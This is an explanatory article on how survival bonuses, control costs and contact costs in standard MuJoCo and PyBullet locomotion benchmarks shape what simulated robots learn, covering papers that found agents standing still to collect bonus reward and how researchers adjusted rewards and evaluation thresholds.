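# Survival bonuses and control costs in standard locomotion benchmark rewards

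## How the benchmark rewards are built

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. A designer writes a formula that gives the agent a number, called the reward, after each decision, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Much of the research uses simulated robots that learn to hop, walk or run.

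The reward for each standard robot increases with forward speed and includes a penalty for using the motors. Most of the robots also receive a fixed bonus at every time step that they haven't fallen. Papers usually report the sum of these terms as the algorithm's performance, and a reader who sees only that total cannot tell how much of it came from walking.

### Steps, episodes and returns

At each short time step of the simulation, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. In these benchmarks, the observation is mostly the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and the action is one torque command for each motor. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in most of this work it is a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting pose to an ending, and the return is the sum of its rewards. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues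 (2016) introduced the software library that made these robots a common standard. They defined the goal as maximising the expected return, and an algorithm's final performance as its average return once learning is complete.

Algorithms rarely train on the plain sum. They give later rewards less weight, through a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, wrote the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

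r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and set γ to 0.99 for their locomotion tasks, so that a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. When they scored the algorithms, they went back to the undiscounted return. The agent therefore trains on one quantity and the paper reports another, and the survival bonus looks rather different in the two.

An episode can end in two ways. Termination means that the robot has fallen or left its permitted range. Truncation means that the episode has reached its step limit, which is 1,000 for all five robots below. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the maintained successor to OpenAI's library, explains why an algorithm has to tell the two apart. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the discounted reward still to come from it. That value is zero after a termination because no more reward can follow.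 After a truncation the robot could have continued, so the algorithm should estimate the reward that would have followed. In a correct implementation, then, the agent loses all its expected future reward when it falls but none when it reaches the step limit.

### Five robots in one simulator

All the robots are simulated in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch the ground. DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and made it open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. The foundation now maintains Gymnasium, a library that includes eleven MuJoCo tasks. In five of them, the goal is to make a legged robot move forward.

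Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top and three motors. Walker2d has a second leg and six motors. HalfCheetah is a running animal with one front leg, one back leg and six motors. These three move only within a vertical plane, so they cannot topple sideways. Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has four legs and eight motors, and is 75 cm tall but weighs only about 900 grams. Humanoid has arms, legs, a bending waist and 17 motors.

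The Farama Foundation calls the MuJoCo tasks unrealistic and dates them to around 2012, before the recent advances in robotics. It also estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, so the details of their rewards matter.

### The formula and its current settings

One formula covers all five robots, with some terms absent for some of them:

reward = forward reward + survival bonus − control cost − contact cost

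The forward reward is a weight times the robot's velocity in the target direction, in metres per second. The survival bonus is a constant that the robot receives at every step while it counts as "healthy", which in practice means its torso is at a permitted height and, for Hopper and Walker2d, not tilted too far. The control and contact costs are each a weight times a sum of squares, of the motor commands for the control cost and of the external forces on the body for the contact cost.

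The table gives the default settings of version 5, the current version, from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages. The highest control cost, calculated from the other columns, is the penalty when every motor runs at its limit, which is a command of 1 for the first four robots and 0.4 for Humanoid.

| Robot | Forward weight | Survival bonus per step | Control weight | Highest control cost per step | Contact weight | Healthy range | Seconds per step |
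|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | none | torso above 0.7 m, tilt within ±0.2 rad | 0.008 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | none | torso 0.8 to 2.0 m, tilt within ±1 rad | 0.008 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | 0.6 | none | no limit, never terminates | 0.05 |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.0005 | torso 0.2 to 1.0 m | 0.05 |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.0000005 | torso 1.0 to 2.0 m | 0.015 |

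The environments share a reward formula, but their weights differ widely. The control cost is almost negligible for Hopper and Walker2d. A Hopper that ran all its motors at maximum for 1,000 steps would lose 3 points, while an Ant that did the same would lose 4,000, four times the most it could collect in survival bonus. Humanoid's survival bonus is five times that of Hopper, Walker2d or Ant. Dividing the bonus by the forward weight gives the speed at which the forward reward equals the bonus, which is 1 m/s for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant but 4 m/s for Humanoid.

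Ranges for falling vary as well. Hopper has to keep its torso within about 11 degrees of upright, while Walker2d may lean 57 degrees before its episode ends. (Hopper also terminates if any of its other positions or velocities goes beyond 100 in either direction, and Ant if a value stops being finite, but these are guards against a simulation that has blown up.)

Ant's contact cost can never exceed about 0.04 per step, because the simulator first limits each of 78 force readings to between −1 and 1. Humanoid's documentation is unclear about the cap. The list of settings caps the contact cost itself at 10, but the printed formula caps the squared force before applying the weight, which would make the term negligible. The same page also misprints the length of a simulator tick, giving 0.001 seconds in one place and 0.003 in the next. Only 0.003 is consistent with the 0.015 seconds per step in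 the table.

Users can change most of these numbers with one argument when loading the robot, and some have changed between releases of the library while the robot's name stayed the same. Readers therefore need the exact version and settings to interpret a return.

### Where the terms came from

According to the Hopper documentation, the robot comes from Erez, Tassa and Todorov's 2011 paper, *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*. Their controller used a model of the robot, not reinforcement learning, to keep replanning its movements while it hopped. They showed that the controller could recover from almost any push and still work after they altered the robot's body.

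The reward took its present shape in two 2015 papers by John Schulman and colleagues. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, which introduced a widely used learning algorithm, the Hopper reward is velocity minus a tiny penalty on joint effort, plus 1 for every state in which the robot has not fallen. According to a note under the learning curves, Hopper and the two-legged walker can reach a score of −1, which matches the bonus with its sign reversed, by balancing in place without any forward velocity. This mattered for the paper's comparison because one of the rival algorithms never found a gait that moved either robot forward.

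In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) extended this reward formula to three dimensions. At each step, the robot earned its forward velocity plus a constant (0.2 for the biped and 0.05 for the quadruped), minus penalties on joint torque and impacts. They explained that the constant encourages longer episodes, and that without it the penalties might teach the robot to end the episode as fast as it can.

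Duan and colleagues then gathered such tasks into rllab, a public benchmark of 31 control problems. They kept the survival bonuses of 1 for Hopper, 0.05 for Ant and 0.2 for the humanoid, and gave the walker none. OpenAI Gym followed within months, and Brockman and colleagues note that it adapted a few of its robot tasks from rllab. Schulman co-authored all four papers from 2015 and 2016, which helps explain why their rewards are similar.

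The size of the constants did change. Ant's bonus rose from 0.05 to 1, Humanoid's rose from 0.2 to 5, and the walker, which had no bonus, now has one of 1. Humanoid's forward weight also rose, from 1 to 1.25, so its bonus grew twentyfold relative to that weight. The paper on Gym lists the robots but not their rewards, so it gives no reason for the increase. The version history on the Farama Foundation's Humanoid page records no change to the bonus, which suggests that it has been 5 since Gym's early days.

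### When a constant matters

It may seem odd that adding a constant to every reward could change anything. Whether it does depends on how episodes end.

Suppose that every episode lasts the same number of steps, N. A bonus of b per step then adds bN to the return of every policy, good or bad. The best policy stays the best, and the gap between any two policies stays the same. This is HalfCheetah's situation, since it never terminates, and a survival bonus there would do nothing except inflate the scores. (Ratios would still suffer. Add 1,000 points to returns of 1,000 and 2,000, and an algorithm that was twice as good looks only half as good again.)

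Now let a fall end the episode after T steps. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

b + γb + γ²b + … + γ^(T−1)b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

which grows with T. Without discounting it is simply bT. The bonus has become a payment for survival time, and policies differ in survival time.

An example using Humanoid's forward weight and ignoring the cost terms shows how much the survival bonus matters. One policy stands still for 1,000 steps. Another walks at 2 m/s and falls after 300 steps, having covered 9 metres. With no bonus, standing earns 0 and walking earns 750. With rllab's bonus of 0.2, standing earns 200 and walking 810. With the current bonus of 5, standing earns 5,000 and walking 2,250. Standing earns more once the bonus exceeds about 1.07. At a bonus of 5, the walking policy would need to average more than 9 m/s over its 300 steps to match the standing one.

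A humanoid that walked at 2 m/s for the full 1,000 steps would earn 7,500, more than either of these policies. In this example the bonus still ranks good walking highest, but it changes the order of the lower-scoring policies, which a learner has to pass through. An agent that has learned to stand may have to try many clumsy steps that end in falls before it finds a walk that scores higher. Standing is then a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves the score, although a quite different behaviour would. The bonus can also change which policy ranks highest if the fastest gait leads to more falls than a slower one.

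Removing the bonus can also cause problems, because early in training a robot flails without getting anywhere. Each step earns roughly nothing and incurs a penalty c for motor use, so the return over T steps is about −cT. The quickest way to improve it is to end the episode by falling over at once. With a bonus larger than c, each further step increases the return instead. Duan and colleagues recognized how hard these terms are to balance. They describe their locomotion tasks as having local optima that include staying at the origin and diving forward slowly, which they attribute to the penalties for excessive control and for falling.

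Discounting weakens the incentive to survive, but only late in the episode. With γ at 0.99 and a bonus of 1 per step, surviving 50 steps is worth 39.5 points, 100 steps 63.4, and 500 steps 99.3. The total can never exceed 100. Measured from the start of the episode, surviving 1,000 steps instead of 500 therefore adds less than one point to the discounted return that the agent is trained to maximize. It adds 500 points to the undiscounted return that the paper reports.

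### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add a shaping term, a reward component whose purpose is to make learning easier and not to state the goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one family of such terms is safe, and Schulman and colleagues restate the result in their paper. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential; it might be the height of the torso. Then, whenever the robot goes from state s to state s′, add to the reward

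γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. (If the episode can terminate, this requires the final state's potential to be zero.) The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's discounted return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

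The survival bonus nearly fits this pattern. If every healthy state has the same potential, −b/(1 − γ), each step between healthy states adds exactly b, just as the bonus does. The fallen state has potential zero, so the formula also adds a reward of b/(1 − γ) when the robot falls, which the survival bonus lacks. This reward equals all the future bonuses the robot loses by falling, so with it every policy would collect the same total bonus. At a discount of 0.99, it would be 100 points for Hopper and 500 for Humanoid.

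In the benchmarks, a robot that falls receives no further reward, so the survival bonus changes which policies score highest. Arguably it should, because a walker that falls over has failed at walking. Researchers disagree about whether these reward terms are part of the task or only part of the training.

### From return to speed

With the table one can often turn a published return back into something physical. Write R for the return, T for the number of steps, C for the total of the costs, b for the bonus and w for the forward weight. Then

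average speed = (R − bT + C) / (wT)

and the distance covered is that speed times T times the seconds per step.

For Hopper, the Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800, the return at which the library regards the task as solved. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the survival bonus supplies 1,000 points and the control cost subtracts at most 3, a negligible amount. The remaining 2,800 points require an average speed of 2.8 m/s, or a little over 22 metres in the 8-second episode. A Hopper that only balanced in place would earn about 1,000 points, 26% of the threshold.

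The calculation requires the episode length, which papers often leave out. A Hopper return of 2,000 could come from a robot that hops at 1 m/s for the full 8 seconds and covers 8 metres, or from one that goes at 3 m/s, covers 12 metres and falls after 4 seconds. Averages over many episodes are even harder to interpret, because they can mix long slow runs with short fast ones.

For robots with a heavy control cost, the return and episode length together are not enough to determine the average speed. An Ant that scores the threshold of 6,000 and survives all 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points from the survival bonus, but the control cost may have subtracted anything from almost nothing to 4,000 points, so its average speed could be anywhere from 5 to 9 m/s. The top of that range would require every motor to run at its limit throughout the episode, so the true speed is probably nearer the bottom,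 but the return alone is not enough to confirm this. Version 5 of the library returns each reward term separately at every step, so an author who logs them can report the speed next to the score.

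## Humanoid: 5,000 points for standing still

A Humanoid that stands still for a full episode earns about 5,000 points, all from its survival bonus. The goal given on OpenAI Gym's GitHub wiki page, *Humanoid V1*, is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over, and a robot standing still only avoids falling. Three Berkeley researchers, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), found that their learning algorithm produced robots that stood still. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, they responded by changing both the reward they trained on and the score they counted as success.

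### What earlier papers counted as success

Researchers often compare algorithms by the number of episodes each one needs before its average return passes a threshold. *Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) set the threshold for Humanoid at 2,500. A robot can collect that much by standing still for 500 steps, or 7.5 seconds, even if it then falls over. The paper's algorithm passed the threshold after 14,750 episodes and reached a best average of at least 3,492, while two older algorithms reached at most 918 and 552. All of these are below the 5,000 points a robot gets for standing still. The Q-Prop robot may well have moved forward at a good speed before it fell, but the return alone doesn't show whether it did.

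Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, used a threshold of 5,280, slightly more than a standing robot earns. This was about 90% of their simplest policy's final score of 5,873, and they checked by eye that policies with such scores were proficient. Mania and colleagues did not consider either threshold meaningful for locomotion, given the bonus. They instead used 6,000, a figure from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017). *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* reports how long its algorithm took to reach that score but gives no reason for choosing it.

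Converting the scores to speeds makes the differences clearer. With the costs ignored, the speed formula for a Humanoid that stays up for all 1,000 steps reduces to

average speed = (return − 5,000) / 1,250

in metres per second. An episode lasts 15 seconds.

| Return | Average speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (standing still) | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| 5,280 (threshold of Rajeswaran and colleagues) | 0.22 m/s | 3.4 m |
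| 6,000 (threshold of Mania and colleagues) | 0.80 m/s | 12 m |
| 11,600 (best result of Mania and colleagues) | 5.28 m/s | 79 m |

These papers used version 1 of the robot, and the conversion assumes that its forward weight was 1.25, as in version 5. Accounting for the control cost could raise each moving robot's estimated speed by at most 0.22 m/s, and accounting for the contact cost could raise it somewhat more.

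The lower threshold, 5,280, is 88% of the higher one, 6,000, but corresponds to only 28% of the speed. The choice of threshold also affects how fast an algorithm appears to learn. The linear policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues needed 79,800 episodes to reach 5,280. Mania and colleagues estimated from the published learning curves that the same method needed about 130,000 episodes to reach 6,000.

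Still, a return of 5,280 can come from a robot that creeps along at 0.22 m/s for the whole episode or from one that walks at 1.15 m/s and falls at step 820. So Rajeswaran and colleagues may have been right that their policies walked well, and Mania and colleagues were also right that the return doesn't prove it. Even a robot that scores 6,000 is walking slowly by human standards if it lasts the whole episode.

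### Random search over linear policies

Mania and colleagues looked for the simplest method that could solve the standard benchmarks. Their policy is a single matrix M rather than a neural network. Each of Humanoid's 17 motor commands is a weighted sum of the 376 numbers in the observation, so M has 6,392 weights. The policy is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same commands for the same observation.

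They called the training method augmented random search, or ARS. It starts with every weight at zero and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw N random matrices δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape as M, with every entry drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each δ, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. Record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
3. Rank the random directions by the better of their two returns and keep the best b of them. (This step is optional.)
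4. Change the weights by adding α/(bσ) · Σ (r₊ − r₋)δ, where the sum runs over the directions kept, α sets the size of the step, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns used.
5. Update a running mean and standard deviation for each observation. The policy uses them to put all its inputs on a common scale.

Step 4 moves M towards δ if adding δ to the weights gives a better return than subtracting it, and away from δ otherwise. The average of these moves over many random directions approximates the direction in which the return rises fastest. For Humanoid, the authors list N = b = 230, ν = 0.0075 and α = 0.02 on GitHub. Since N = b, step 3 discards nothing. Each update therefore takes 460 episodes.

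Basic random search neither divides by σ nor rescales the inputs. Without the rescaling, Mania and colleagues could not train Humanoid at all. Dividing by σ matters because a small change to a good policy's weights can make the robot fall early, so the returns vary more as training goes on. They reported that without this division, the updates at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

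### Why the search stops at standing

With the survival bonus, ARS found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. The ARS paper describes these policies as likely local optima and explains that the bonus discourages the search from exploring policies that fall early, which the search has to do before it can discover walking.

Suppose one set of weights makes the robot stand and a nearby set makes it run at 2 m/s and fall at step 500, after 15 metres. The runner earns 5 + 1.25 × 2 = 7.5 points per step, or 3,750 in total, while the stander earns 5,000. To outscore the stander while still falling at step 500, the runner would need more than 10 points per step, which means running faster than 4 m/s.

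More generally, a robot that falls at step T outscores the stander only if its average speed exceeds

4,000/T − 4

metres per second. That is 1 m/s for a fall at step 800 but 12 m/s for a fall at step 250, which is close to the top speed of an elite human sprinter. A learner's first attempts at walking usually end much sooner than that. A robot that stumbles forward at 1 m/s and falls at step 100 gets 625 points.

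If the stander and the 2 m/s runner are the pair in step 4, with the runner as M + νδ, then r₊ − r₋ is 3,750 − 5,000 = −1,250, and the update moves the weights away from running. Without the bonus, the runner earns 1,250 and the stander earns nothing, so the difference is +1,250 and the same two episodes move the weights towards running.

Mania and colleagues chose this remedy. They subtracted the survival bonus from the reward when training Humanoid and the three other robots that have one, then evaluated the finished policies with the default reward, which includes the bonus. Their code does this with a single setting, which shifts the reward by 5 points per step for Humanoid.

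Removing the bonus could teach the robot to fall immediately, but this risk is small for Humanoid. The reward for moving forward at 0.22 m/s offsets even the highest control cost, and a policy whose weights are all zero sends no motor commands, so its control cost is zero.

What the paper lacks is a count. Mania and colleagues did not report how many of their runs with the bonus ended in standing, or how this varied between robots. In the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, they recommended testing algorithms on many seeds to find out how often they end in local optima, but their own large study of seeds trained without the bonus. Their experience is good evidence that the bonus can trap this algorithm, and says little about how often. (A later experiment on Walker2D varied the bonus directly, with values of 0, 1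 and 5.)

Later software still includes the setting. Stable Baselines3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.ars.ars* has an option that adds a constant to every step's reward to cancel a survival bonus. The default is zero, so anyone who runs ARS on Humanoid without changing it trains with the full bonus.

### What ARS found without the bonus

ARS needed an average of 142,600 episodes over three seeds to reach a return of 6,000 on Humanoid, about the number estimated for Rajeswaran and colleagues' method. Its best policy had an average return of about 11,600, the highest the authors had seen in the literature. They tried 84 settings for Humanoid with three seeds each, so this was the best of roughly 250 runs, not a typical outcome.

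In a blog post about the work, Recht described returns above 11,000 as almost twice the success threshold of Salimans and colleagues. The gap in speed is much wider, at 5.28 m/s compared with 0.8 m/s, a factor of 6.6. Both robots collect 5,000 points for staying up, which obscures most of this difference. The code's documentation calls the fast policy's gait a gallop. Recht called it "very goofy" and doubted that it would work on a real robot.

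ARS takes little computation, so the researchers could repeat the training with 100 different seeds after choosing the settings. On a machine with 48 processors, a quarter of the Humanoid runs reached 6,000 points within 13 minutes, half within 21 minutes and three quarters within 45. According to Recht, training was slow on almost a quarter of the seeds, and these produced some peculiar gaits, such as hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirling motion.

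ARS trained without the survival bonus, so the bonus can't have produced these gaits. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the Humanoid reward as based on velocity in the positive x direction, which is fixed in the simulated world. This forward reward permits the gaits because it doesn't depend on which way the robot faces or how many legs it uses. Salimans and colleagues had already seen Humanoids walk sideways and backwards. Recht showed four gaits that reach 6,000 and thought that none looked particularly realistic. A threshold of 6,000 therefore excludes standing still but still allows hopping.

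The comparison may also be unfair, because ARS trained on an altered reward, while the paper took its rivals' scores from papers that had trained on the benchmarks' own rewards. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer was convinced by the results and called them startling. Another objected that the algorithm had been customized to specific problems, and found the Humanoid comparison uncompelling. This objection has some force against the paper's ranking of algorithms by learning speed, because removing the bonus might also have helped the other algorithms, or hurt them, but it has less force against the finding that a linear policy can score 11,600, since that score comes from the default reward.

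### Why other algorithms walk despite the bonus

Many researchers trained walking robots with the survival bonus, even though it also rewards standing still. Mania and colleagues conjectured that its designers probably meant it to help stochastic policies, which add random noise to every action during training. The noise keeps the robot moving, so the policy can't settle into perfect stillness and has to learn to stay upright before it can learn much else. Schulman and colleagues also trained stochastic policies, though they didn't mention noise when they explained their own bonus in 2015.

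Rajeswaran and colleagues' results show that noise does make the task harder. Their linear Humanoid policy scored 5,873 with randomly sampled actions and 6,440 when they used the policy's average action at each step instead.

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*. They compared two algorithms on versions of the five robots in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. The first was the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, which is related to ARS but more elaborate, and also searches by changing the policy's weights. The second was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that explores through random actions. The PyBullet reward included a bonus of 2 per step for the humanoid and 1 for the other robots, along with several costs.

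The evolution strategy got higher returns than PPO on all four robots other than the humanoid, but PPO's robots walked much better when the researchers measured distance travelled. On those four, most runs of the evolution strategy had found a posture in which the robot could stay still, collect the survival bonus and avoid the costs. Its humanoids moved on the spot to delay their fall. A Humanoid-v5 did something similar in 2026, moving its legs without getting anywhere.

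Pagliuca and colleagues next designed rewards to suit the evolution strategy. Rewarding speed alone was enough for the hopper and the walker. The half-cheetah also needed a small penalty for joints at their limits, and the ant a bonus of just 0.01. The humanoid needed a larger bonus and other terms, without which it learned to make an unrealistic jump forward and then fall. Its final reward included a bonus of 0.75. With these new rewards, the evolution strategy produced good gaits in most runs. PPO did badly with them on every robot but the humanoid, and the researchers concluded that PPO needs a large bonus to start improving and to keep its training from degenerating.

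This fits the conjecture, and Pagliuca and colleagues proposed the same explanation, but they did not isolate it, and the two algorithms differ in much more than the randomness of their actions. Discounting may also contribute. ARS compares undiscounted sums of rewards, so a stander's 5,000 points count in full. PPO usually discounts, and with γ at 0.99 the stander's bonuses are worth only 500 points from the start of the episode, while the runner who falls at step 500 is worth about 745. Discounting reverses their order, and a robot running at 2 m/s needs to stay up for only 110 steps to beat standing, instead of 667. Varying the noise and the discount separately could show how much each contributes.

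Not every search over weights gets stuck. Pagliuca and colleagues tested the evolution strategy on the MuJoCo Humanoid with the bonus in place, and it averaged 5,661 over ten runs. One possible reason is that it replaces the returns with their ranks before each update, which Salimans and colleagues said makes it less likely to fall into local optima early in training. But the standard deviation was about 1,400, so the average could easily include some robots that ran and others that only stood.

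## Walker2D: training with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) tested the effect of the survival bonus on the two-legged walker by changing the size of the bonus and keeping everything else the same. The test was part of a study of eight choices designers make when they turn a movement task into a learning problem. The walker learned to walk with the default bonus of 1, but not with a bonus of 0 or 5.

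### The experiment

Reda and colleagues used the PyBullet version of the walker, whose reward differs somewhat from MuJoCo's. As Pagliuca and colleagues describe it, the reward at each step is the robot's speed towards a distant target, plus 1 point if it stays upright. There are penalties for the electricity its motors would use, the size of its motor commands and each joint pushed to its limit, and a 1-point penalty for falling. The policy chooses commands 60 times a second, so each metre of progress is worth about 60 points, as is each second spent upright at the default bonus.

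The researchers used TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one neural network to choose the motor commands and two others, the critics, to predict the discounted reward that will follow. It adjusts the first network towards commands for which the critics predict more reward, and trains both critics on the lower of their two predictions because such predictions tend to be too high. The discount factor was 0.99, and during training the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every command.

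The walker was trained ten times with each bonus (0, 1 and 5), using the same ten seeds, and all the policies were tested with the bonus removed. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best test returns. With no bonus the walker fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never stepped forward.

Removing the bonus from the test was essential to this result. In another experiment in the same paper, TD3 averaged 2,459 points on the walker with the default reward. If each policy had been tested with its own training reward, the standing robot would have scored about 5,000, twice as much as the walking one. That average also confirms that the default bonus produces real walking. At most 1,000 of those points can come from the bonus, and the other 1,459 require at least 24 metres of progress in under 17 seconds.

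Testing three values on one robot does not show where the range of workable bonuses begins or ends. A bonus of 0.1 might have been enough, and a bonus of 3 might have been safe. Reda and colleagues report averages over the ten runs and don't say how many ended in each behaviour. They also warn that other algorithms, and more realistic robots, may respond differently.

### Why the walker falls or freezes

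Reda and colleagues attribute both failures to local optima, and a comparison of returns supports this explanation. Without a bonus, a forward fall earns a few dozen points, while the walker trained with the default bonus would earn at least 1,459. With a bonus of 5, standing earns 5,000, and that same walker would earn about 6,459 if it stayed up for the whole episode. Good walking therefore scores highest under all three rewards, but TD3 did not learn it with a bonus of 0 or 5.

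With no bonus, a robot early in training earns about 30 points if it topples forward and its torso travels half a metre, so toppling is an easy early improvement. To do better, it has to put a foot out in time to catch itself. A clumsy attempt probably slows the body without preventing the fall, so it earns less than toppling freely. With a bonus of 1, the robot also scores more by delaying the fall, even before it can take a useful step.

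A large bonus causes trouble later, once the robot can balance. Suppose it tries to set off at v metres per second, and the attempt ends in an immediate fall with probability p. Standing earns b per step, walking earns b + v, and a fallen robot earns nothing more. Ignoring the costs, the attempt pays off on average only if

(1 − p)(b + v) > b, which means p < v/(b + v)

With a bonus of 1, trying to walk at 1 m/s is worthwhile if the robot fails less than half the time. With a bonus of 5, it has to fail less than one time in six. A robot that falls on one attempt in three would therefore gain from trying at the default bonus of 1 but lose at 5. Discounting doesn't change this, since it reduces both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

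The same calculation for the MuJoCo Humanoid, which has a bonus of 5 and a forward weight of 1.25, gives a limit of one failure in five. That is close to the setting at which the PyBullet walker froze. But several algorithms have trained the Humanoid to walk with its default reward, so the size of the bonus alone does not determine whether a robot gets stuck.

### Commanding joint angles instead of torques

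The kind of command that the policy issues also matters. Instead of torques, many animation and robotics researchers let the policy choose a target angle for each joint, and leave the torque to a simple controller:

torque = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's current angle, q̄ is its target angle, q̇ is its angular velocity, and k_p and k_d are constants the designer sets. The controller acts like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target.

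Reda and colleagues found that standing still is easier to learn when the policy outputs angles instead of torques. The policy only has to output one fixed set of angles, and the springs hold the robot in that posture while it collects the bonus. A policy that outputs torques has no such springs and has to correct each sway itself. Of the robots they tested, the walker got stuck standing still most severely, even though its bonus was the default of 1, which had worked with torques.

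They avoided the problem by changing how episodes began. Normally each joint starts within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of a standard pose. For the first 180,000 steps of training, they drew each starting angle at random from a range 30% as wide as the joint's full range. Once the walker had learned a basic gait, they returned to the standard start. For the other robots, they doubled the exploration noise to 0.2.

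Reda and colleagues don't explain in detail why varied starts help, but holding one fixed posture is unlikely to keep a robot from falling when it starts in many different poses. Their experiments with torque control also suggest that varied starts help. A walker trained only from the standard start scored 2,459 from that start but 644 from the varied poses, while one trained from the varied poses scored 2,359 from them. Walkers using joint-angle control often learned faster at first but sometimes ended with a lower return than those using torque control.

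### Algorithms that need the bonus and algorithms it traps

TD3 failed without the bonus, but Mania and colleagues' random search worked better without it. Their study used MuJoCo and linear policies, so the simulator or the type of policy might have caused the difference. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) makes both explanations less likely. Milano and Nolfi trained four algorithms on the PyBullet hopper and walker, with and without the bonus, ten times each. They measured the distance the robots travelled, which the bonus cannot inflate.

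Besides TD3 and PPO, the experiments included the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues and SAC (soft actor-critic). SAC resembles TD3, but its policy samples actions from a learned distribution, and training rewards the policy for keeping those actions varied.

| Algorithm | How it explores | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | changes the policy's weights | walks | stands still |
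| PPO | random actions | falls after a few steps | travels further |
| TD3 | noise added to actions | fails on the walker and in some hopper runs | travels further |
| SAC | random actions, kept varied | walks in most runs | similar average, less variation between runs |

The evolution strategy and TD3 respond in opposite ways to the bonus within the same simulator, so the difference between MuJoCo and PyBullet cannot be the whole explanation. The evolution strategy trained a neural network here, so its response does not require a linear policy. The TD3 result agrees with Reda and colleagues' results for bonuses of 0 and 1.

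But whether an algorithm needs the bonus depends on the task. Milano and Nolfi also tried a harder two-legged walking task, Bipedal Hardcore, where all four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it. They concluded that the bonus helps when an algorithm cannot learn to walk without it and hinders learning otherwise.

### What remains untested

Mania et al. and Pagliuca et al. both suspected that random actions explain the difference, since noise makes it harder to balance and impossible to stay perfectly still. This explanation fits PPO, whose action noise starts with a standard deviation near 1, about as large as the strongest command.

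TD3's results are harder to explain this way. In the experiment by Reda and colleagues, its noise was only a tenth as large, yet it still needed the bonus. SAC's policy is random by design, but it mostly managed without the bonus. Milano and Nolfi infer that the algorithms must also differ in how well they explore, whether or not their policies are random.

They did test noise on the evolution strategy, using the PyBullet hopper, walker and humanoid. A tiny amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01, improved the hopper and the humanoid and made no significant difference to the walker. The kind of noise PPO uses made all three worse. But this experiment did not compare rewards with and without the bonus, so it does not show whether an evolution strategy with noise would start to need the bonus.

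Value learning is another possible explanation. TD3, PPO and SAC learn to predict future rewards, while random search and the evolution strategy do not. A critic trained only on falls has no examples of the reward that follows a successful step, so it may assign the highest value to the quick gain from toppling. Random search and the evolution strategy also explore by changing the policy's weights, which alters its behaviour consistently for a whole episode, whereas independent noise at each timestep may cancel out before the robot completes a stride.

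These explanations are hard to separate because the algorithms that learn values in these experiments also explore through their actions. Some reinforcement learning algorithms perturb the policy's weights instead. Milano and Nolfi cite two but did not include either in their comparison. Training such an algorithm with and without the bonus would help show which difference matters.

Milano and Nolfi argue that comparing algorithms without tuning the reward for each one can be useless. That seems too strong if the aim is to learn which algorithm performs best with a given reward. But the warning is fair for readers who use a benchmark ranking to judge which algorithm is best at learning to walk, because whether the evolution strategy walked at all in these experiments depended on the bonus.

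### Later changes to the bonus

Researchers still adjust the survival bonus for each robot. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) replaced the usual rewards with occasional rewards for progress. They removed Ant's survival bonus so that it could not gain reward just by staying alive, but kept a very small one for Hopper and Walker2d to stop them from collapsing immediately. The walker received 2 points for every 0.2 metres. DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, averaged 12.5 points, or at most about 1.3 metres, and the paper's new algorithm averaged 79.5, or about 8 metres. The tiny bonus clearly did not make walking easy, but the infrequent rewards also made the task harder, and Na and Lee did not vary the bonus separately.

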